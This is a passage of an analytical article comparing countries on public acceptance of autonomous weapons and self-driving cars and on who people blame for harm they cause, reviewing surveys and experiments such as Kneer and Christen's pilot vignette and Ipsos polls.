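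The readers also saw the warning in unusual conditions. Their answers counted only if they passed a comprehension test, they gave their opinions straight after reading, and they heard no opposing argument. Horowitz's descriptions of useful weapons were also one-sided. Carpenter mentions a related problem in polls on drones. Sarah Kreps found that these polls inflated support by assuming the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when the questions dropped that assumption, and fell further when they let people consider civilian casualties.

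An accountability statement rests on a similar assumption, that the officers will actually be held accountable. If a defence ministry made this statement in public, Human Rights Watch would soon object that a commander can escape conviction because nobody could foresee what the weapon would do. A researcher could reproduce this exchange by dividing respondents into four groups, which read the statement, the objection, both, or neither. Suppose the statement raises acceptance by 6 points among people who read nothing else, but by only 1 point among those who also read the objection. A typical experiment would report the 6-point rise, but the ministry's gain in practice would be closer to 1 point.

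An argument about who will be punished could also prompt people who had never considered accountability to think about it, and a firm promise to hold someone accountable might then count for more than it does in a scenario that mentions it once. The promise could also be more persuasive if it were repeated, or if a named minister made it instead of an anonymous text. Horowitz proposed testing moral, humanitarian and military arguments on both sides. To find out whether any effect lasts, researchers would have to ask the same people again some weeks later.

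## Whether the findings hold across countries

Suppose a Danish town and an Indian town both announce that the director of the company running their driverless night buses will be held responsible for injuries. People in the two towns may differ in how much they already like driverless buses and in whom they blame when a bus hits a cyclist. The announcement may also win over more people in one town than in the other.

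These differences can occur independently. For example, Indians could be far more willing than Danes to accept the bus, and the announcement could still raise acceptance by 5 percentage points in both towns. Polls measure how acceptance varies between countries, and questionnaires about accidents measure whom people blame. But to find out whether the announcement has the same effect in every country, researchers have to assign it at random in each one, which they have rarely done.

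### Danaher's retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher described the retribution gap in 2016. Kneer and Christen, whose experiment tests the idea, set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns for itself cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
2. In some cases it is not fair to hold any programmer, user or owner responsible either.
3. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them.
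4. People will therefore look for someone to punish when nobody deserves it.

Danaher took the first two steps from the debate about responsibility gaps and added the claim about human nature. He feared that people would satisfy their wish to punish by blaming programmers or owners who had taken every precaution. They might also blame the machine and excuse a careless human, and companies could encourage this. If the wish to punish went unsatisfied too often, people might lose trust in the law.

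In a footnote to the March 2023 draft of their article, Kneer and Christen say the evidence that people are innately retributive is mixed, because many psychologists think punishment serves social purposes. Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) accepts most of the argument and examines the step from how people feel about punishment to how they ought to feel.

If Danaher is right about the retribution gap, an accountability statement should reassure people wherever they want someone punished for harm, because it gives them somebody to punish. The effect should therefore appear in many countries.

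### One war crime, three countries

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's bombing case into a vignette and gave it to people in the United States, Japan and Germany in their own languages. In the vignette, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Each respondent was randomly assigned to read that the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions.

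Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were for it. Each question about moral responsibility followed one about causal responsibility, which was meant to help people distinguish the two. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people, using a different crowdworking site in each country. They excluded anyone who failed an attention test, answered in under 15 seconds or was not a native speaker, which left 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans.

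People thought the bombing about equally wrong whoever had flown the aircraft, but they divided the responsibility differently. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

| Difference in moral responsibility | US | Japan | Germany | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot rated above robot pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| General rated higher for sending the robot than for sending Woods | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
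| Gap between the two versions when pilot and general are averaged | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The gaps in the last row are not statistically significant. The general's higher rating roughly offset the robot's lower one, so people assigned about as much total responsibility for the robot's bombing as for the human's. By contrast, the Australians who read about car crashes assigned more total blame when a machine was driving, though they rated five parties.

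The robot's average responsibility rating was clearly above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and did not differ significantly from the middle in Japan. American and German participants clearly held the general responsible only when he had sent the robot, whereas Japanese participants held him responsible in both versions.

Kneer and Christen's discussion misdescribes the result for the general. They write that people tend to "partly exculpate" humans higher in the chain of command who work with an autonomous system, and cite the ratings of the general as evidence. Those ratings show the opposite in all three countries. The sentence appears in both the 2023 draft and the article that *Science and Engineering Ethics* published in October 2024.

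Participants held a general who sent a robot less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. The comparison involves different acts, since the general ordered an attack on a factory and the pilot killed men who had surrendered. The article concludes, more accurately, that people are willing to hold humans responsible for harm that AI systems cause while those humans are in charge.

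The study supports Danaher on one point: people do find somebody responsible in a case where Sparrow thinks nobody is. But participants answered questions about responsibility, not about whether the general or the robot should be punished. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors evaded punishment more easily by delegating tasks to machines than to people, so judgements of punishment may not follow judgements of responsibility.

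These results suggest that an accountability statement naming the commander would mostly repeat what people in all three countries already think. It could still be news to someone who holds him responsible but expects him to go unpunished.

Kneer and Christen write of "astonishing homogeneity" across the three cultures. The direction of the effects was indeed the same everywhere, but the samples were too small to show that their size was. If each country's respondents divided evenly between the two versions, the difference between the American and German effects has a standard error of about

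SE ≈ √( 2/51 + 2/58 ) ≈ 0.27

so the study would usually have detected only a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations or more. The effect on the pilot's rating was in fact 0.60 larger in Germany than in the United States. The test for differences between the three countries gave p = 0.088, which is weak evidence that they differ and no evidence that they are alike.

### Robots that fail to act, in Japan and the United States

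Some researchers expect Japanese people to judge robots differently because robots are supposedly seen as humanlike helpers in Japanese culture. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested this with a hypothetical mining accident. A runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Earlier American studies had found that people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing.

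Komatsu and colleagues predicted that culture would affect what people think a robot ought to do more than how much they blame it. Blame depends on working out who caused what and why, and people seem to do this in similar ways in different countries. In two experiments, Japanese and American participants showed the same pattern of extra blame for the robot that failed to act. An earlier study by Komatsu had not found this pattern in Japan, but its methods differed from those of the American research.

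The two countries differed more in whether people would judge the robot at all. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the 240 Japanese participants who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, for example by writing that it was only a machine. In the earlier American studies, 32 per cent did so. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect differences in method, because the samples came from different websites in different years and the researchers had to identify such comments in two languages.

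Americans blamed the mining robot more than the repairman, but American participants in Kneer and Christen's study held the robot pilot less responsible than the human pilot. The difference between the scenarios may explain this. A repairman who freezes faces a painful choice that most people can imagine, so he may get sympathy that a machine does not, whereas a pilot who bombs prisoners has no such excuse.

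### Drivers and carmakers in Britain and the United States

In January 2022 YouGov asked Britons and Americans who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes in autonomous mode. Among Americans, 46 per cent named the person in control and 40 per cent named the company. Only 37 per cent of Britons named the person in control, but they were nearly as likely as Americans to name the company.

Much of the difference comes from people who had no opinion. Twenty-three per cent of Britons and 12 per cent of Americans answered "don't know". Among those who did choose, the shares naming the person in control were

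Britain: 37/77 ≈ 48 per cent

United States: 46/88 ≈ 52 per cent

so the gap shrinks from 9 points to about 4. It would be larger if undecided Britons leaned towards the company. The British question also went out on the day that the law commissions for England, Wales and Scotland published their proposals to protect users of self-driving cars from prosecution, which may have affected some answers. A British law that makes the company answer for the driving would match the views of some of the public, but it would surprise many others.

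### Acceptance of autonomous weapons

Support for autonomous weapons differs widely between countries when pollsters ask without giving a scenario. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019) reports the answers of 18,795 adults surveyed in late 2018. Support was highest in India (50 per cent), Israel (41), Brazil (36) and China (32), and lowest in Turkey and the Netherlands (both 12). In Japan only 14 per cent supported the weapons, but fewer than half (48 per cent) opposed them, because more than a third were unsure.

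A country's figure can change quickly. Human Rights Watch, which coordinates the campaign that commissioned the 2018 poll, compared it with a nearly identical Ipsos poll from January 2017. Opposition had risen by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fallen by 10 in Russia. Some of this may be a real change in opinion, but the question had changed slightly, and views that move this much in two years are probably not very firm.

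In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf and colleagues ran an experiment to compare the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They did this because earlier experiments had relied almost entirely on Americans and often described terrorist targets, which might inflate approval. The 2022 American drone experiment did both.

According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risk affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

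The effect of accuracy found among Americans in 2022 was therefore not limited to them or to strikes on terrorists. But the experiment did not include an accountability statement, so it did not test whether the null result for that statement holds in Brazil, Germany or China.

Jungherr and colleagues found higher support for military AI in China and Taiwan than in Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their January 2026 survey asked 1,000 people in each country to rate how appropriate six uses were on a scale from 1 to 7. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, which probably sounds more acceptable than the weapons in the Ipsos poll.

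Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for the six uses was between countries. The other 95 per cent was between people in the same country. Jungherr and colleagues put the variance between countries at 0.079, so the variance within them is about

0.079 / 0.048 − 0.079 ≈ 1.57

A typical country's average differs from the overall average by about 0.28 points, while a typical person differs from their own country's average by about 1.25 points, so nationality is a weak predictor of a person's view.

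Differences between countries shrank by about half when the researchers controlled for attitudes toward AI and military force. In every country, people who expected AI to benefit society were more supportive, as were those more willing to use force. Countries seem to differ partly because these attitudes are more common in some than in others. Similarly, an accountability statement might have the same effect on worried people everywhere but a larger average effect where more people are worried.

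Context can also matter more than nationality. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people in Japan to decide how to fight a battle in an enemy city. Sending soldiers would cause 10 casualties on their own side, plus 100 among enemy combatants and 100 among civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would cause none on their own side and 100 in total on the other. Participants were more willing to use the autonomous weapons than the researchers had predicted, although Japan was one of the least supportive countries in the Ipsos poll. However, the scenario gave the weapons an obvious advantage, and the researchers kept only 445 of 1,200 responses after quality checks.

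### Where accountability is a common worry

The Ipsos poll also asked opponents for their reasons. Across countries, an average of 54 per cent were concerned that the weapons would be "unaccountable", with shares ranging from 32 per cent in Brazil to 77 per cent in Israel. Argentina, Mexico, Colombia and India were above 70 per cent, while the United States was near the bottom, at 36 per cent. One half of the published table gives the average as 48 per cent, which does not match the country figures.

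Multiplying by the share of people who opposed the weapons gives a rough estimate of how common the worry is in the whole sample:

United States: 0.52 × 0.36 ≈ 19 per cent

Colombia: 0.73 × 0.74 ≈ 54 per cent

This worry was less common in the United States than in Colombia. If an accountability statement reassures only people who have it, the American null result may understate the effect such a statement could have elsewhere.

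The comparison is rough. Colombian opponents ticked about 2.2 reasons each and Americans about 1.6, so Colombians may just be more willing to tick boxes. The American answers also fit badly with other evidence, since only 19 per cent of American opponents ticked technical failures, but mistakes were the main worry of respondents who explained their choice of drone in their own words four years later. The estimate also leaves out any supporters who worry about accountability.

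### Where researchers have tested accountability statements

The following table compares nine countries on the three questions. A dash means that none of the studies described so far answers the question for that country.

| Country | Support for and opposition to autonomous weapons, Ipsos 2018 | Blame | Effect of naming who answers or pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24%, 52% | Robot pilot less responsible than a human, its general more | No detectable effect on the choice of drone, 2022 |
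| China | 32%, 60% | – | Slightly more trust in welfare decisions when officials answer, published 2025; buyers value freedom from liability for crashes, 2022 |
| Germany | 14%, 72% | As in the US, with a larger gap between pilots | – |
| Japan | 14%, 48% | As in the US | – |
| Great Britain | 21%, 54% | 37% hold the person in control responsible for a self-driving car's crash, 2022 | – |
| Brazil | 36%, 46% | – | – |
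| India | 50%, 37% | – | – |
| Denmark | Not in the poll | – | Strong preference for medical AI with a responsible physician, published 2021 |
| Singapore | Not in the poll | – | Responsibility the most important feature of medical AI, published 2025 |

The last column can't be used to compare countries because the experiments also differed in other ways. The American experiment was about drone strikes, the Chinese ones were about welfare payments and cars, and the Danish and Singaporean ones may have combined assigning responsibility with having a doctor make the decision. These studies therefore can't show whether Chinese people are more responsive than Americans or whether people respond differently to welfare than to war.

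The findings may well differ between countries, because the threat that an officer will face trial depends on trust in the courts or the army, and trust can matter in one country but not in another. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, but found no such link in the other five countries. The differences were tiny, about 0.05 points of support for each point of trust, but they suggest that people interpret the same question in light of their own country's situation.

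Repeating the American drone experiment in a second country at the same size would not settle the matter. The difference between two countries' effects has a larger standard error than either effect alone. With about 195 people per group and 14 per cent choosing the autonomous drone at the start, the minimum detectable difference between the two countries is

2.8 × √( 4 × 0.139 × 0.861/195 ) ≈ 0.14

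or 14 percentage points. That is larger than any effect of accountability that the original experiment left possible. To detect a 5-point difference where acceptance is near 50 per cent, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group, or some 12,500 in two countries.

Researchers comparing countries would also have to decide what counts as the same effect. Starting from the Ipsos figures, an odds ratio of 1.5 in both countries would raise support from 14 to about 20 per cent in Germany and from 50 to 60 per cent in India. A researcher who reports only the odds ratio, or only the change in percentage points, could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the countries differ.

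### Who is in the samples

Most of these surveys took place online, and internet users in some countries are not typical of the population. Ipsos warned in 2019 that its samples from ten of the 26 countries represented a more affluent, connected population. The six countries with the most support for autonomous weapons, from India to Peru, were all among those ten. Richer and better-connected people may be more at ease with new technology, which would make these countries look more accepting than they are. This cannot explain all the differences between countries, because Turkey was also among the ten and had the strongest opposition.

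Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes a survey of 20,025 adults. Its samples in nine countries, including Brazil, China and India, were again more urban, more educated or more affluent than the national population.

Kneer and Christen's comparison has a similar weakness, because the participants in each country came from a different crowdworking site. Crowdworkers can differ more from other people in their own country than countries differ from one another. Awad and Levine's Mechanical Turk workers, for example, favoured the machine over the human driver far more than a representative sample of Americans did. If the workers on the German site were unusual in a similar way, the result would look like a trait of Germans in general.

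### Translating accountability

A translated vignette may differ in meaning from the original. Komatsu and colleagues had one translator translate their scenario into Japanese and another translate it back into English without seeing the original. They then compared the two English versions and revised the Japanese. This catches obvious errors but can miss differences in connotation.

Words for responsibility are especially hard to translate. The ordinary Japanese word for responsibility, *sekinin*, also covers liability. The usual term for accountability, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means a responsibility to explain. Japanese respondents told that an officer has *setsumei sekinin* for civilian deaths may imagine a press conference, while Americans told that an officer will be held accountable may imagine a trial. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating the consequence, for example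 that the officer will be tried in a military court.

People in different countries may use a rating scale differently even when the questions are well translated. Jungherr and colleagues translated their questions from German and then tested whether the answers had the same structure in every country. They could compare average scores across countries only if they scored lethal and non-lethal uses separately, so comparisons of a single average for all six uses are less reliable.

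### Countries that nobody has asked

Kneer and Christen point out that the United States, Japan and Germany are all educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The nine-country survey included China but not Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea or Turkey, where people may think about military AI quite differently because of the wars they have seen or fear. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) included India, France, Japan and the United States, but they asked which stories about such weapons resonate with the public, not who should answer for harm.

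India is the poorest country in the Ipsos polls of 2018 and 2024, and South Africa is the only African one. The American drone experiment described a strike on a Nigerian village, but no one has asked a sample of Nigerians who should be held accountable for such a strike. People who might be hit by drone strikes could care more about accountability than people whose army launches them, or they might only want the strikes not to happen.

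An accountability statement could also work differently where courts are weak. If people expect officials and companies to escape punishment, a promise that someone will face trial gives them new information, which should increase its effect. But they also have more reason to doubt it. Researchers working in such a country would need to ask respondents whether they believed the promise as well as whether it changed their minds.
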